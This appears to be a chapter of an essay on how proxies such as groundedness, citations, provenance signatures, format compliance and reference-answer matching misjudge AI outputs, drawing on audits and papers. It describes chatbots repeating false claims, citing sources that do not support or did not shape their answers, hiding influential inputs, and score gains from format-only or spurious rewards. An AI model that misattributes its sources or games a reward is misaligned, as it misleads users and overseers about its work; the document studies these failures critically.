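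An experiment with an invented disease shows that a chatbot can repeat a source's claims while leaving out clear signs that they are false. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed) about "bixonimania", an eyelid condition they attributed to screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the name of the papers' lead author translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one of the papers contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up". By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to excessive exposure to blue light.

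The second premise failed because the papers were false. The fifth also failed, because one sentence in the methods section contradicted everything else in the paper. A checker given only the description of the symptoms would have passed Gemini's reply, but one given the whole paper might have caught the error.

The experiment is limited as evidence about groundedness because nobody scored the replies against a document, and some of the chatbots may have picked up the term in training without retrieving any page. Osmanovic Thunström also told Scientific American (*This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*) that when she described only the symptoms, the chatbots reached bixonimania only after ruling out conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions. The preprints also misled human readers. A peer-reviewed article cited one of them and named bixonimania as an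 emerging condition, which gave later systems a more respectable document to rely on. The preprint server has since removed both papers.

### Chatbots that search the web

When a chatbot answers from a live web search, anyone who can publish a page can supply the passages it uses. NewsGuard regularly audits leading chatbots by asking them about false claims circulating in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated the false claim in 18% of responses in August 2024 and in 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to 0%. NewsGuard attributes the rise in repeated false claims to the chatbots gaining web search, no longer declining to answer, and starting to treat unreliable sites as credible.

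Much of the increase comes from the fall in refusals. In August 2024, the chatbots answered 69% of the prompts and repeated the false claim in 18% of all prompts, so about 26% of their answers (18/69) were false. A year later they answered every prompt, and 35% of the answers were false. If the 2024 chatbots had answered every prompt with the same error rate, they would have repeated the false claim in 26% of prompts. About 8 of the 17 points of increase therefore come from answering more prompts, and about 9 from a higher error rate. This assumes that the prompts they declined were no harder than the rest; if they were harder, answering more prompts accounts for a larger part of the increase.

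Chatbots in these audits repeat a false claim, decline to answer or correctly debunk the claim, and the share of debunks also rose, from 51% to 65%. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledges in its press release that the broader failure rate, which counts refusals as failures, fell from 49% to 35%. Which year looks better depends on how much worse a falsehood is than a refusal, compared with how much better a correct answer is than a refusal.

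The audits in between make the trend less clear. The table adds Talbot and Olson's results for June and those in NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The last column is calculated from the others.

| Audit | Repeated the claim | Declined | Debunked it | False share of actual answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
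| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

Between July and August 2025, the rate of false claims rose by 15 points, nearly as much as it rose over the whole year from August 2024. In July, a smaller share of the answers chatbots gave were false than in August 2024, even though they answered nearly every prompt. NewsGuard suggests that July had fewer fast-moving news events, so fact-checks had time to appear before the chatbots searched. If so, the rate depends heavily on whether accurate passages have been published yet, and a comparison of two Augusts is weak evidence of a trend.

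The samples are also small. The June audit's 330 responses came from only eleven chatbots and a handful of claims, so one widely repeated story like the cargo plane's can shift the total, and the sample for each chatbot is smaller still. The Decoder reports that Perplexity went from debunking every claim in August 2024 to repeating almost half of them a year later. Perplexity already used web search in 2024, so adding search can't explain its decline. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that some prompts imitate malicious users trying to get round a model's safeguards, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells data for fine-tuning and guarding AI models against false claims.

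Later audits don't show the rate rising above 35%. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) puts it at just over 28% for eleven chatbots tested on ten false claims. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) repeats the audit with ten claims and the same eleven chatbots, and readers must register to see the full report.

A test from July 2026 is more favourable to the chatbots. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard on 15 false narratives that Russia, China or Iran had spread. They wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the narrative was true, and put all 30 to six popular chatbots with web access. NPR judged the responses using NewsGuard's fact-checks. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine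 had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise.

The chatbots also did better than search engines. For this comparison, NPR counted a chatbot as failing only if it didn't challenge the narrative at all, and a search engine as failing only if every relevant result on its first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the links. Bing's summaries failed to debunk the narratives most of the time, though they appeared for fewer than half of the 30 questions. Microsoft replied that its AI services' responses "were grounded in search results". That may well be true, but it doesn't contradict NPR's finding, because a summary can be faithful to results that are propaganda.

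Comparing NPR's figure with the 35% can't show progress, because NPR used no malicious prompts, tested fewer chatbots and looked only at state propaganda. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context. One response from Meta AI illustrates the dispute. It attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

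NPR also reports that Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce. The second premise is therefore weakest on new and contested topics, where readers are also least able to spot the error.

### "Verifiability, not truth"

A defender of grounding scores might reply that we can only ask for answers that are supported by documents. A language model can't inspect a plane or a monastery, so it seems unfair to mark it down when the documents it depends on are wrong.

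Wikipedia long took a similar position about its human editors. Its policy, as quoted in The Wikipedian's *Verifiability and Truth*, set the threshold for including material at "verifiability, not truth". Readers had to be able to check that a reliable source had already published the material, so editors couldn't add an unsourced claim just because they believed it. There is a good practical case for this, since strangers who can't agree on whether a claim is true can usually settle whether a particular book contains it. *Verifiability, and truth*, an essay by Wikipedia contributors who want a stricter rule, concedes that the policy made editors' work easier by leaving the facts to trusted third parties.

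Critics attacked the phrase for years. In *Wikipedia's New Definition of Truth*, Pickens summarises an essay in which the writer Simson Garfinkel objected that Wikipedia had redefined truth as having appeared in another publication. In October 2011, one editor complained in a debate on Wikipedia's *verifiability rfc* page that the policy openly declared published falsehood "perfectly fine".

A few months later, the historian Timothy Messer-Kruse supplied a case in *The "Undue Weight" of Truth on Wikipedia* (2012), which describes ten years of research on the Haymarket riot of 1886, when someone threw a bomb at an anarchist rally in Chicago. According to The Dish's *Wikipedia Is Not Truth* (2012), he tried to correct a long-standing error in Wikipedia's article on the riot, citing trial testimony and his own peer-reviewed work. Another editor rejected the change under the "undue weight" rule,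 which gives minority views less space than popular ones, and told him not to delete what most sources supported.

Both versions of the Haymarket story had sources, so both were verifiable, and the editor chose between them by counting sources. NewsGuard suspects that chatbots similarly treat a claim's frequency as a sign of its reliability. Counting sources would have kept bixonimania out while only two preprints mentioned it, but it fails when most sources have copied the same mistake.

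In 2012, after a long consultation recorded in Wikipedia's *Verifiability/2012 RfC*, three administrators found a consensus for rewriting the policy's opening, but left the status of the phrase itself open. The contributors' essay now refers to the phrase in the past tense, and explains that even under the old wording, verifiability was a minimum requirement and never a sufficient one. A draft in Wikipedia's *Verifiability/RfC* says that editors could not add an unsourced claim just because they were convinced it was true, but that they were to discuss a sourced claim that looked doubtful, and often to reword it as an opinion.

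So the Wikipedia policy doesn't really support the case for grounding scores. It covered what contributors were allowed to add, and explicitly distinguished that from what is true. An evaluator who reports a grounding score as a measure of accuracy ignores this distinction.

The reply also understates what a system can do with documents alone. The date-aware search for French tax law used only published texts and raised the share of correct answers from 2.7% to 98.3%. In NPR's test, ChatGPT pointed out that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media rather than audited data. A system can compare sources, check dates, identify who is speaking, and decline to answer when the sources are poor. Menick and colleagues rejected a fixed list of trusted sources because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every topic. They suggested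 having a second model look for quotes that count against the answer. It is fair to expect systems to do these things, but checking an answer against a single passage measures none of them.

For some tasks, though, groundedness is itself the goal, so there is no need to infer truth from it. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract, the minutes of a meeting or an account of a witness's testimony wants to know what the source contains. If the witness lied, a faithful summary repeats the lie, and an assistant that silently corrected it would have done the job badly. These tasks don't need the second premise, but they still need the fourth and fifth, since a summary of a superseded contract, or one that omits the early termination clause, can mislead as badly as an invented one.

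A small change in wording can turn a question about what a document says into a question about what is true. A tenant who asks how much notice his lease requires the landlord to give needs an answer grounded in the lease. If he asks how much notice the landlord has to give, the lease may not settle it, because in many places the law sets a minimum that a lease can't reduce.

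## Citations and records of origin

Search assistants usually attach links to their answers so that readers can check the sources. A reader may take such a citation to show that the source exists, that it supports the claim, that the model used it to reach the claim, or that it is reliable. Each of these can be true without the next being true.

Suppose someone asks an assistant "What is the capital of Germany?" and gets a short answer with one citation. The first two cases below adapt an example from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025).

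| What holds | What fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists. | It doesn't support the claim. | The assistant answers "Berlin" and cites a real article about Berlin's nightlife. |
| The source exists and supports the claim. | The model didn't use it. | The assistant answers "Berlin" from memory, then looks for a page that agrees and cites it. |
| The source exists, supports the claim, and the model used it. | It isn't reliable. | The assistant finds a quiz site that gives Bonn as the capital, answers "Bonn" and cites the site. |

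The citation in the last row meets three of the four conditions, yet it is the only one attached to a false answer.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

Existence is the easiest of the four to check, because a program can look up each reference in a register. *BizSage* (2026), which presents an AI system for business research, checked literature surveys by several systems this way, and human reviewers examined the references missing from the register. One system, InternAgent-1.5, had invented only five references, but about 40% of its real ones came from unrelated fields, and a check for invented references would have passed all of these. BizSage's developers were judging a competitor, so the 40% needs independent confirmation.

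A scoring rule can also treat relevance as support. In *AstaBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI research agents, a model judge that has only a reference's title and no quotation must count the reference as supporting if the title suggests that the paper is likely to be relevant. By that rule, a book called *A Short History of Berlin* would count as support for almost any claim about the city.

Tracing a bad citation is harder when several models write a report together. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) follows errors through a system in which one model, the researcher, reads about a topic and writes notes, and another, the orchestrator, turns the notes into a report. In one case, the researcher invented a procedure for a Google cloud service, with commands that aren't in the documentation, and cited the real documentation page. In another, it cited an OECD report for statistics that the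 report doesn't support, though they appeared in other documents it had read. The orchestrator then copied the figures and the citation into the final report. This error would pass a check of the final report against the notes, and also a check of the figures against everything the researcher had read. A checker would find it only by comparing the figures with the OECD report.

### An audit of Google's AI Overviews

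*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) is the most recent large audit of citations in a deployed search assistant. It examines AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. The researchers ran 55,393 trending American searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and got an overview for 7,583 of them. They used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the text of the pages its overview cited.

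| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly. | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it only in broader terms. | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict. | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim. | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No page text that the researchers collected supports it. | 7.0% |

The first two rows count as supported, which leaves 11% unsupported. Because an overview contains about 13 claims on average, only 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim. One contradicted claim was that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. According to a page the overview cited, the spacecraft loops around the Moon without entering orbit.

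WashU (2026), the researchers' university, describes the 11% as an upper limit. The researchers didn't collect posts from Reddit, YouTube and similar sites, so they couldn't find support that appeared only there. If such posts supported every incorrect or omitted claim in an overview that cited one, the unsupported share would fall to 5.3%. Weather forecasts and school closures also changed after the overview appeared and before the researchers saved the cited page.

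But the audit was lenient in other ways, so 11% isn't an upper limit on bad citations. The checker accepted a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it, and the median overview cited eight pages, so the audit would miss a link placed next to the wrong sentence. The "vague" category also includes some weakly supported claims. For example, one overview gave 10:30 p.m. as the scheduled end of the 2026 Oscars, but its sources gave that time for the 2025 ceremony and mentioned how long ceremonies usually last.

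Two human annotators reviewed 20 of the model's verdicts of each kind and agreed with 98 of the 100. The two verdicts they rejected were too generous, one "clear" and one "vague". One label covers 85% of all claims, and 20 cases are too few to estimate its error rate precisely.

In 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences generated by four early AI search engines. That result is now mainly of historical interest, and comparing it with the 89% for AI Overviews would exaggerate the improvement, because the 2023 audit scored whole sentences against their own citations. A sentence with one supported and one unsupported claim would fail in that audit but count as half right in the Google audit.

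### Whether the model used the source

Wallat and colleagues call a citation *faithful* if the model retrieved the cited document and the document both supports the claim and causally influenced it. This is stricter than faithfulness to the source, the common name for groundedness, which requires only support. They call a citation *post-rationalised* when the model answers from memory and then finds a document that agrees. The reader can't tell the two kinds of citation apart, because both can point to the same page.

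Their experiment used Command R+, which Cohere had trained to answer from retrieved passages and cite them. They first had the model answer real search questions, each with five passages from Wikipedia. They then took a short phrase from its answer that had a citation, added it to a passage the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked the question again. For a question about who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, they added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model answered "Carl Weathers" again, but this time it cited the Nixon passage alongside its two original sources.

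| Passage that received the phrase | New answers that kept the phrase | Altered passage cited for it |
|---|---|---|
| A passage retrieved for an unrelated question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A passage that the model had judged relevant but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| A passage that it had cited for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The paper's abstract reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That figure is how often the model cited a passage that the researchers had altered to attract a citation, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary citations. The altered passages may have contained some real evidence, since a passage about *Rocky* that ends with an actor's name hints at the answer. When the researchers checked this by giving the model only the altered passage, it reproduced the phrase in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% or more when it had the originally cited passages.

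The experiment shows that this model placed some citations by matching words, but not that its answers came from memory. In the *Rocky* example, the model may have read the answer in one of the two genuine sources and then cited a third because the name matched. The results come from one 2024 model, so current rates may be quite different.

Citations can also leave out sources that a model used. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a paper on how brands appear in AI search, cites work by Strauss and colleagues showing that assistants visit pages they don't cite.

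### Removing the source

A more direct way to test whether a model used a source is to remove the source and see whether the answer changes. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) applied this test mainly to answers suggested by the user in *Did the Model Use That?*. They asked each question once with the suggestion and four times without it. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model adopted it but gave that answer in at most one of the four runs without it. They counted it as non-influential if the model rejected it, or if the model gave the suggested answer in at least three of those four runs. They did not score the remaining cases.

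The model also had to end its response with a line naming what it had relied on. An *omission* is an influential suggestion missing from this line, and a *false attribution* is a non-influential suggestion included in it. Nine of eleven frontier models credited only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5.5 credited 55%, but it also credited 23% of the non-influential ones.

Zhou and colleagues then trained four smaller models on their own responses, changing only the final line to match the result of the removal test.

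| Model | Omissions before → after | False attributions before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% |

After training, omissions fell for all four models, but false attributions rose for two of them. Qwen3-8B made almost no false attributions before training because it hardly ever credited anything. Averaging its accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions corrects for this, and that average rose from 0.49, about chance, to 0.86. It rose only to 0.77 when the answer agreed with the suggestion, where a reader can't judge influence by comparing the two.

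Learning to credit one type of source didn't automatically transfer to others. A version of Qwen3-8B trained only on user suggestions got worse at crediting the output of software tools, and its average accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on four types of source fixed this and also improved results on longer passages that argued for a wrong answer. The exact rates are uncertain because the main test had only about 30 to 95 influential cases per condition, all with short answers.

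The removal test has a conceptual limit too. A model that reads a page naming Berlin as Germany's capital will answer "Berlin", but it would have done so without the page. The test therefore counts the page as having no influence, even if the model used it in computing the answer. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers whether the answer depends on the source, and that a source can reinforce an answer without changing it.

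The importance of knowing whether a model used the source it cites depends on what the reader wants the citation for. To check that Berlin is the capital of Germany, she needs only a page that supports the claim. If she suggested the answer herself and wants a second opinion, it matters a great deal what influenced the model, because a model that merely repeats her suggestion gives her no new evidence. Influence also matters after a retraction, when someone needs to know which answers would change without the retracted paper.

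### Whether the source is reliable

In the Google audit, Xu and colleagues scored cited websites on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, based on expert and public ratings of news sites. The cited sites averaged 0.73, against 0.61 for all the links on the first page of results. But users mostly look at the top links, and on searches where both had scores, the first link averaged 0.78, against 0.74 for the overview's sources. About 40% of the citations had no score. Each score also covers a whole site, and highly rated sites ran the false story about the Chinese cargo plane.

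A source's reliability depends on the claim it is cited for as well as on its publisher. Forum AI, a startup that evaluates chatbots, asked four of them more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, the chatbots cited state-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT or China's Global Times in 35% of responses to foreign-policy questions. That is worrying if the citation supports a claim about who shelled a town. But Global Times may be a good source for what the Chinese government wants readers to believe, and the 35% figure doesn't separate the two uses. Forum AI also graded the answers with its own AI model.

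### What a signed record establishes

*Provenance* is the record of where a claim, file or dataset came from and how it changed. For photographs, video and audio, the main technical standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A signed record under this standard works roughly as follows:

1. A camera or editing program computes a hash of the file, a short string that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the content.
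2. It puts the hash in a record with statements about the file, such as the device, the time, the edits, or the use of an AI generator.
3. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate from a recognised issuer links that key to a company or device.
4. Anyone who receives the file can recompute the hash, verify the signature and check the certificate.

If all the checks pass, the recipient knows that someone with access to the key signed these statements about this file, and that neither the statements nor the file has changed since. If an editing program later adds its own signed record, the recipient can also follow the declared history of edits.

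The checks don't establish that the statements are true. A camera can sign an authentic photograph of a staged scene, and a news agency can sign a genuine video with a false caption. Under C2PA's guiding principles, its specifications should not judge whether provenance data is good or bad, only whether the statements belong to the file, are well formed and are free from tampering. A missing record also proves little, because many programs strip such data when a user uploads or copies a file.

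The same reasoning applies to datasets. If a hospital signs a set of labelled X-rays, a developer can confirm that her copy is identical to the one the hospital released. If a radiologist mislabelled 300 of the images, the developer's copy will contain the same errors, and the signature will still be valid.

The SolarWinds attack is a well-documented case of a validly signed file that was harmful. In early 2020, attackers who had been inside the American company's systems since at least September 2019 inserted a backdoor into Orion, its network-management software. SolarWinds signed the infected updates with its own certificate and distributed them, and up to 18,000 customers installed one. A customer who checked the signature would have learned, correctly, that the update came from SolarWinds and had not been changed since the company signed it, but the attackers had inserted the backdoor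 before the signing.

Knowing the origin was still useful. Once investigators found the backdoor, customers could compare their files with the affected releases, and they knew which company had to explain what had happened. A signature also makes impersonation harder, because an attacker without the key has to steal it or break into the signer's systems. Citations are useful in a similar way, because a reader who sees that "Bonn" came from a quiz site can discount it.

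These benefits depend on someone doing the checking. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports on a 2026 Reuters Institute survey. Across 27 of the markets surveyed, only 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from chatbots to the original sources.

A record of origin must also contain what a checker needs. Ding and colleagues found that 83% of the 24 AI research systems they examined had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run. The "Robot Scientist" projects of the 2000s, which were earlier automated laboratories, logged each hypothesis and its origin in machine-readable form. This let a reviewer trace a published result back to the hypothesis behind it, which code alone doesn't allow.

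## Correct format and valid structure

A program can read a log or a model's output only if the text follows a fixed format. *Format compliance* means that an output has the required form. At a minimum, the output must *parse*, which means a program can split it into its parts without a syntax error. It may also have to fit a *schema*, a list of the fields a record must contain and the type of value each can hold. Many schemas for language models describe records in JSON, a text format that puts each value next to the name of its field.

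Format compliance also covers instructions that a short program can check, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) call "verifiable instructions" in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Their benchmark has about 500 prompts, covering 25 types of these instructions. A prompt might ask for an essay of over 400 words that uses the term "AI" at least three times, and an essay can meet both requirements even if everything it claims is false.

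Correct format is the easiest of the common proxies to check. A format checker needs only the output and the rules, whereas a groundedness checker needs a document and usually a model judge. Format checks also run almost instantly and give the same result every time. If an output passes, another program can read it, which matters in practice because software such as a hospital's prescribing system can't use a record it can't read.

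### A valid record with the wrong dose

Suppose a doctor's note says that a patient takes 50 mg of atenolol, a blood-pressure drug, once a day. A model turns the note into this record:

`{"drug": "atenolol", "dose": 500, "unit": "mg", "times_per_day": 1}`

The dose is ten times too high. The hospital's software runs four checks on the record.

| Check | What the program finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
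| Parse | The text is valid JSON. | Pass |
| Required fields | Drug, dose, unit and frequency are all present. | Pass |
| Type | The dose is a number, and the unit is text. | Pass |
| Permitted range | The dose is between 0 and 1,000. | Pass |

The permitted range is wide because the same field holds the doses of every drug, and 500 mg is an ordinary dose of paracetamol.

A separate limit for each drug would catch this error. If the hospital capped atenolol at 100 mg, the software would reject the record, but it would still accept one that wrongly gave the dose as 100 mg. Comparing the dose with the note catches both errors, but the program has to compare doses of the same drug. If the note also mentions 500 mg of paracetamol, a program that only searches the note for "500 mg" will find a match and accept the record.

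The hospital also has reason to keep the limit. If the doctor had written 500 mg by mistake, the record would match the note, and only the limit for atenolol would reveal the error.

### How often valid records contain wrong values

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and required a JSON record as the answer. It scored the record's schema validity separately from the accuracy of its values. GPT-5.4 had the highest overall score.

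| Source text | Records that fit the schema | Values exactly right | Records entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | 99.9% | 82.5% | 48.6% |
| Scanned pages, converted to text | 92.0% | 54.6% | 10.1% |
| Transcripts of meetings | 86.9% | 18.0% | under 1% |

On the Wikipedia passages, the share of records that were valid was 17 percentage points higher than the share of values that were correct, and fewer than half of the records had every value correct. Validity was also a poor guide to which model was more accurate. Nemotron-3-Nano fitted the schema more often than GLM-4.7 (99.1% versus 97.2%) but got fewer values right (77.4% versus 83.0%).

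The scoring exaggerates the gap somewhat because it requires an exact match. In one meeting, the speakers gave a product's target age as "15 to 35 years", and a model recorded "25 to 35". That is a real error, but "15 to 35" would also have scored zero because it omits the word "years". On the Wikipedia passages, GPT-5.4 reaches 88.7% under a softer score that gives credit for shared words. Singh and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning where they could, and newer models may do better. The researchers work for JigsawStack, which has its own model in the ranking.

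### Constrained decoding

Developers can enforce a format while the model is writing. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. In *constrained decoding*, a program removes the tokens that would break the format and scales up the rest so that their probabilities again add up to one. If *V* is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability of a permitted token *t* is

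$$P_C(t)=\frac{P(t)}{\sum_{v\in V}P(v)}$$

Suppose the model has reached the dose field and gives "50" a probability of 0.6, "500" 0.3 and the word "fifty" 0.1, treating each as one token. The schema requires a number, so the program removes "fifty", which raises the probability of "50" to 0.67 and that of "500" to 0.33. The correct dose, "50", is now more likely, but it is still only twice as likely as the wrong one. The program uses only the schema, not the note, so it cannot determine which number is right.

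When constrained decoding works as intended, every output matches the required format, whether or not its content is correct. A format check's sensitivity and false-pass rate are then both 100%, so passing the check doesn't change the odds that an output is correct.

A stricter schema can raise accuracy and still hide errors. Suppose the correct dose of atenolol is 50, and the developer permits only 25, 50 and 100. A model that would have written 500 may well write 50 instead. But if it writes 100, nobody gets a warning, whereas a limit applied after the model had written 500 would have stopped the record and sent it to a pharmacist. A required field can also cause an error, because the model has to make up a dose when the note doesn't give one.

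Commercial versions don't always produce valid output. *ExtractBench* (2026) repeated 210 extractions using the structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%. The schemas were complex, one with 369 fields, and each provider's mode supports only part of the schema language. Singh and colleagues tested enforcement on three models with the meeting transcripts. Compliance rose for two Gemini models but fell from 87% to 81% for GPT-5.4, and changes in the share of correct values ranged from −0.7 to +3.3 points.

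### Whether format constraints lower accuracy

Requiring a format might also make answers worse. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free text with four formats on questions in mathematics, science and logic. Six open-weight models lost 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points on average when the prompt only asked for a format, and 2.3 to 8.7 points when constrained decoding was added. Most of the loss came from the request in the prompt, and letting a model answer freely before reformatting the answer recovered most of it.

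Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, gained one to three points on average when asked for a format. But GPT-5.4 nano lost 16 points on average under constrained decoding, nearly all of them in formats other than JSON.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) defend the technique in *Constrained Decoding*. They tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained output when the prompt and expected format were the same. They also prove that constrained decoding never makes the correct answer less likely. Let *P* be the probability that the model writes the correct answer without constraints, and let *Z* be the product of the permitted probability at each step along that answer. Constrained decoding changes the probability to *P*/*Z*, and *Z* can't exceed 1. The proof assumes that the schema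 permits the correct answer and that the model has already finished reasoning, so it doesn't cover reasoning that the model has to write inside the schema.

The most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, came from limits on the values themselves. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names, and the schema accepted only answers of exactly four letters. The researchers took that limit from the task, and it does carry information about the content.

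Both studies find that the prompt causes most of the loss. They differ on the smaller effect of constrained decoding, perhaps partly because they score answers differently. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer as wrong if a program can't extract it, so constrained decoding raises scores by making answers extractable. Lee and colleagues also look for answers in malformed outputs, which removes most of that gain.

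A sensible compromise is to let the model reason freely and constrain only its final answer. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) reports fully valid output from this method with only 5 to 20 extra tokens. Switching to the constrained format too early cut the reasoning short and lowered results on school mathematics problems by over 30%.

### Rewarding format alone

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program checks a model's answers during training and rewards the correct ones. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced this reward with much weaker ones. One of these, a format reward, went to any response with something inside the typeset box that mathematics models often put around a final answer, even if the contents were wrong.

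Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 |
| Responses picked at random | 21.4 |
| Answers matching an incorrect label | 24.1 |

Rewarding any boxed answer, right or wrong, produced nearly half the gain of rewarding correct answers. Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with this format reward, but the Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse.

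One explanation is that training reinforced a useful behavior the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its responses included code, and 61% of those were correct, compared with 28% of the others. Training with the weaker rewards raised the share of responses with code to about 90% or more. When Shao and colleagues gave the format reward only to responses without Python, the gain disappeared.

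The model may also have memorized the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. When they trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. This is indirect evidence about format, because they tested random and incorrect rewards but not the format reward. Shao and colleagues did test all their rewards on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest written after the models' training data ended, where the weaker rewards changed scores by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

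*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of this debate, considers the cause still open, partly because the studies used different prompts, training settings and models. Shao and colleagues themselves warn in the 2026 revision of their abstract that large gains on Qwen models can occur without any improvement in capability.

Scores can also rise because the scoring program finds more of the answers. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) examined released models trained with rewards for correct mathematics answers. On a question about a runner's speed, the original model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained model put the letter B in a box. Both were right, but a program that reads only boxes marked the original model wrong. When that program scored 500 science questions, training appeared to raise the score by 30.6 points. The gain was 9.8 points when the same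 outputs were scored by a second program that also read answers in ordinary text. The other 20.8 points, or 68% of the apparent gain, came from a change in where the model wrote its answers.

This share was 82% across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. It was 77% when language models read the responses instead of Lyu's program. For a pair of 32-billion-parameter models, it was close to zero. Lyu also chose the prompts and applied the box-reading programs to benchmarks that the programs' developers don't use them for, so 82% isn't an estimate for published results. The effect probably explains little of the gain on MATH-500, because both the original and the trained models boxed nearly all their readable answers there.

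A higher score after format training can therefore reflect better use of existing skills, memorised problems or answers that are easier to find. Rescoring the stored outputs with a second program takes little effort and isolates the effect of easier-to-find answers. New problems and other model families help test the other two explanations. In an essay on such claims, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu add that a trained model should at least beat the original model given a good prompt. If it doesn't, the training may only have done what a few worked examples in the prompt would do without it.

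### Completed safety forms

A completed safety document can also be mistaken for evidence that the safety work was done. Suppose a company's release form requires a section of at least 200 words on misuse testing, a date and a manager's signature. A developer who ran no tests can write 200 words about why misuse testing matters, and the form will pass every check. The completed section shows only that someone filled it in. A reviewer has to check the logs to find out whether the tests took place, and ask someone who understands how people might misuse the system whether the tests were any good.

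Templates are still useful because they make omissions easy to spot, so the reviewer can ask about them. But many online forms can't be submitted until every section has text in it. As with constrained decoding, every submission is then complete. A developer who tested nothing may write "No significant risks identified", and so might one who tested carefully for a month. Reviewers would learn more if developers could answer "not tested", even though more sections would look unfinished.

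## Matching a reference answer or passing a test suite

A format check accepts a dose of 500 mg when the right dose is 50 mg, but a program that compares the output with the right dose catches the error. Most benchmarks store a *reference answer* for each question, and a program counts an output as correct if it matches. For coding tasks, the reference is usually a test suite, a set of small programs that run the model's code and check the results.

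Suppose a benchmark for travel assistants includes the question "When does a train arrive if it leaves at 9:40 and takes 95 minutes?", with 11:15 as the stored answer. An evaluator who takes a high score to mean that an assistant plans journeys well is assuming four things. The first is that the stored answers are right. The second is that no other answer is acceptable, which is true of this question but not of "Name a train that reaches Leeds before noon". The third is that the matching rule accepts equivalent answers, such as "quarter past eleven". The fourth is that the questions are a fair sample of what travellers ask, though many travellers mainly want to know what to do when a train is cancelled.

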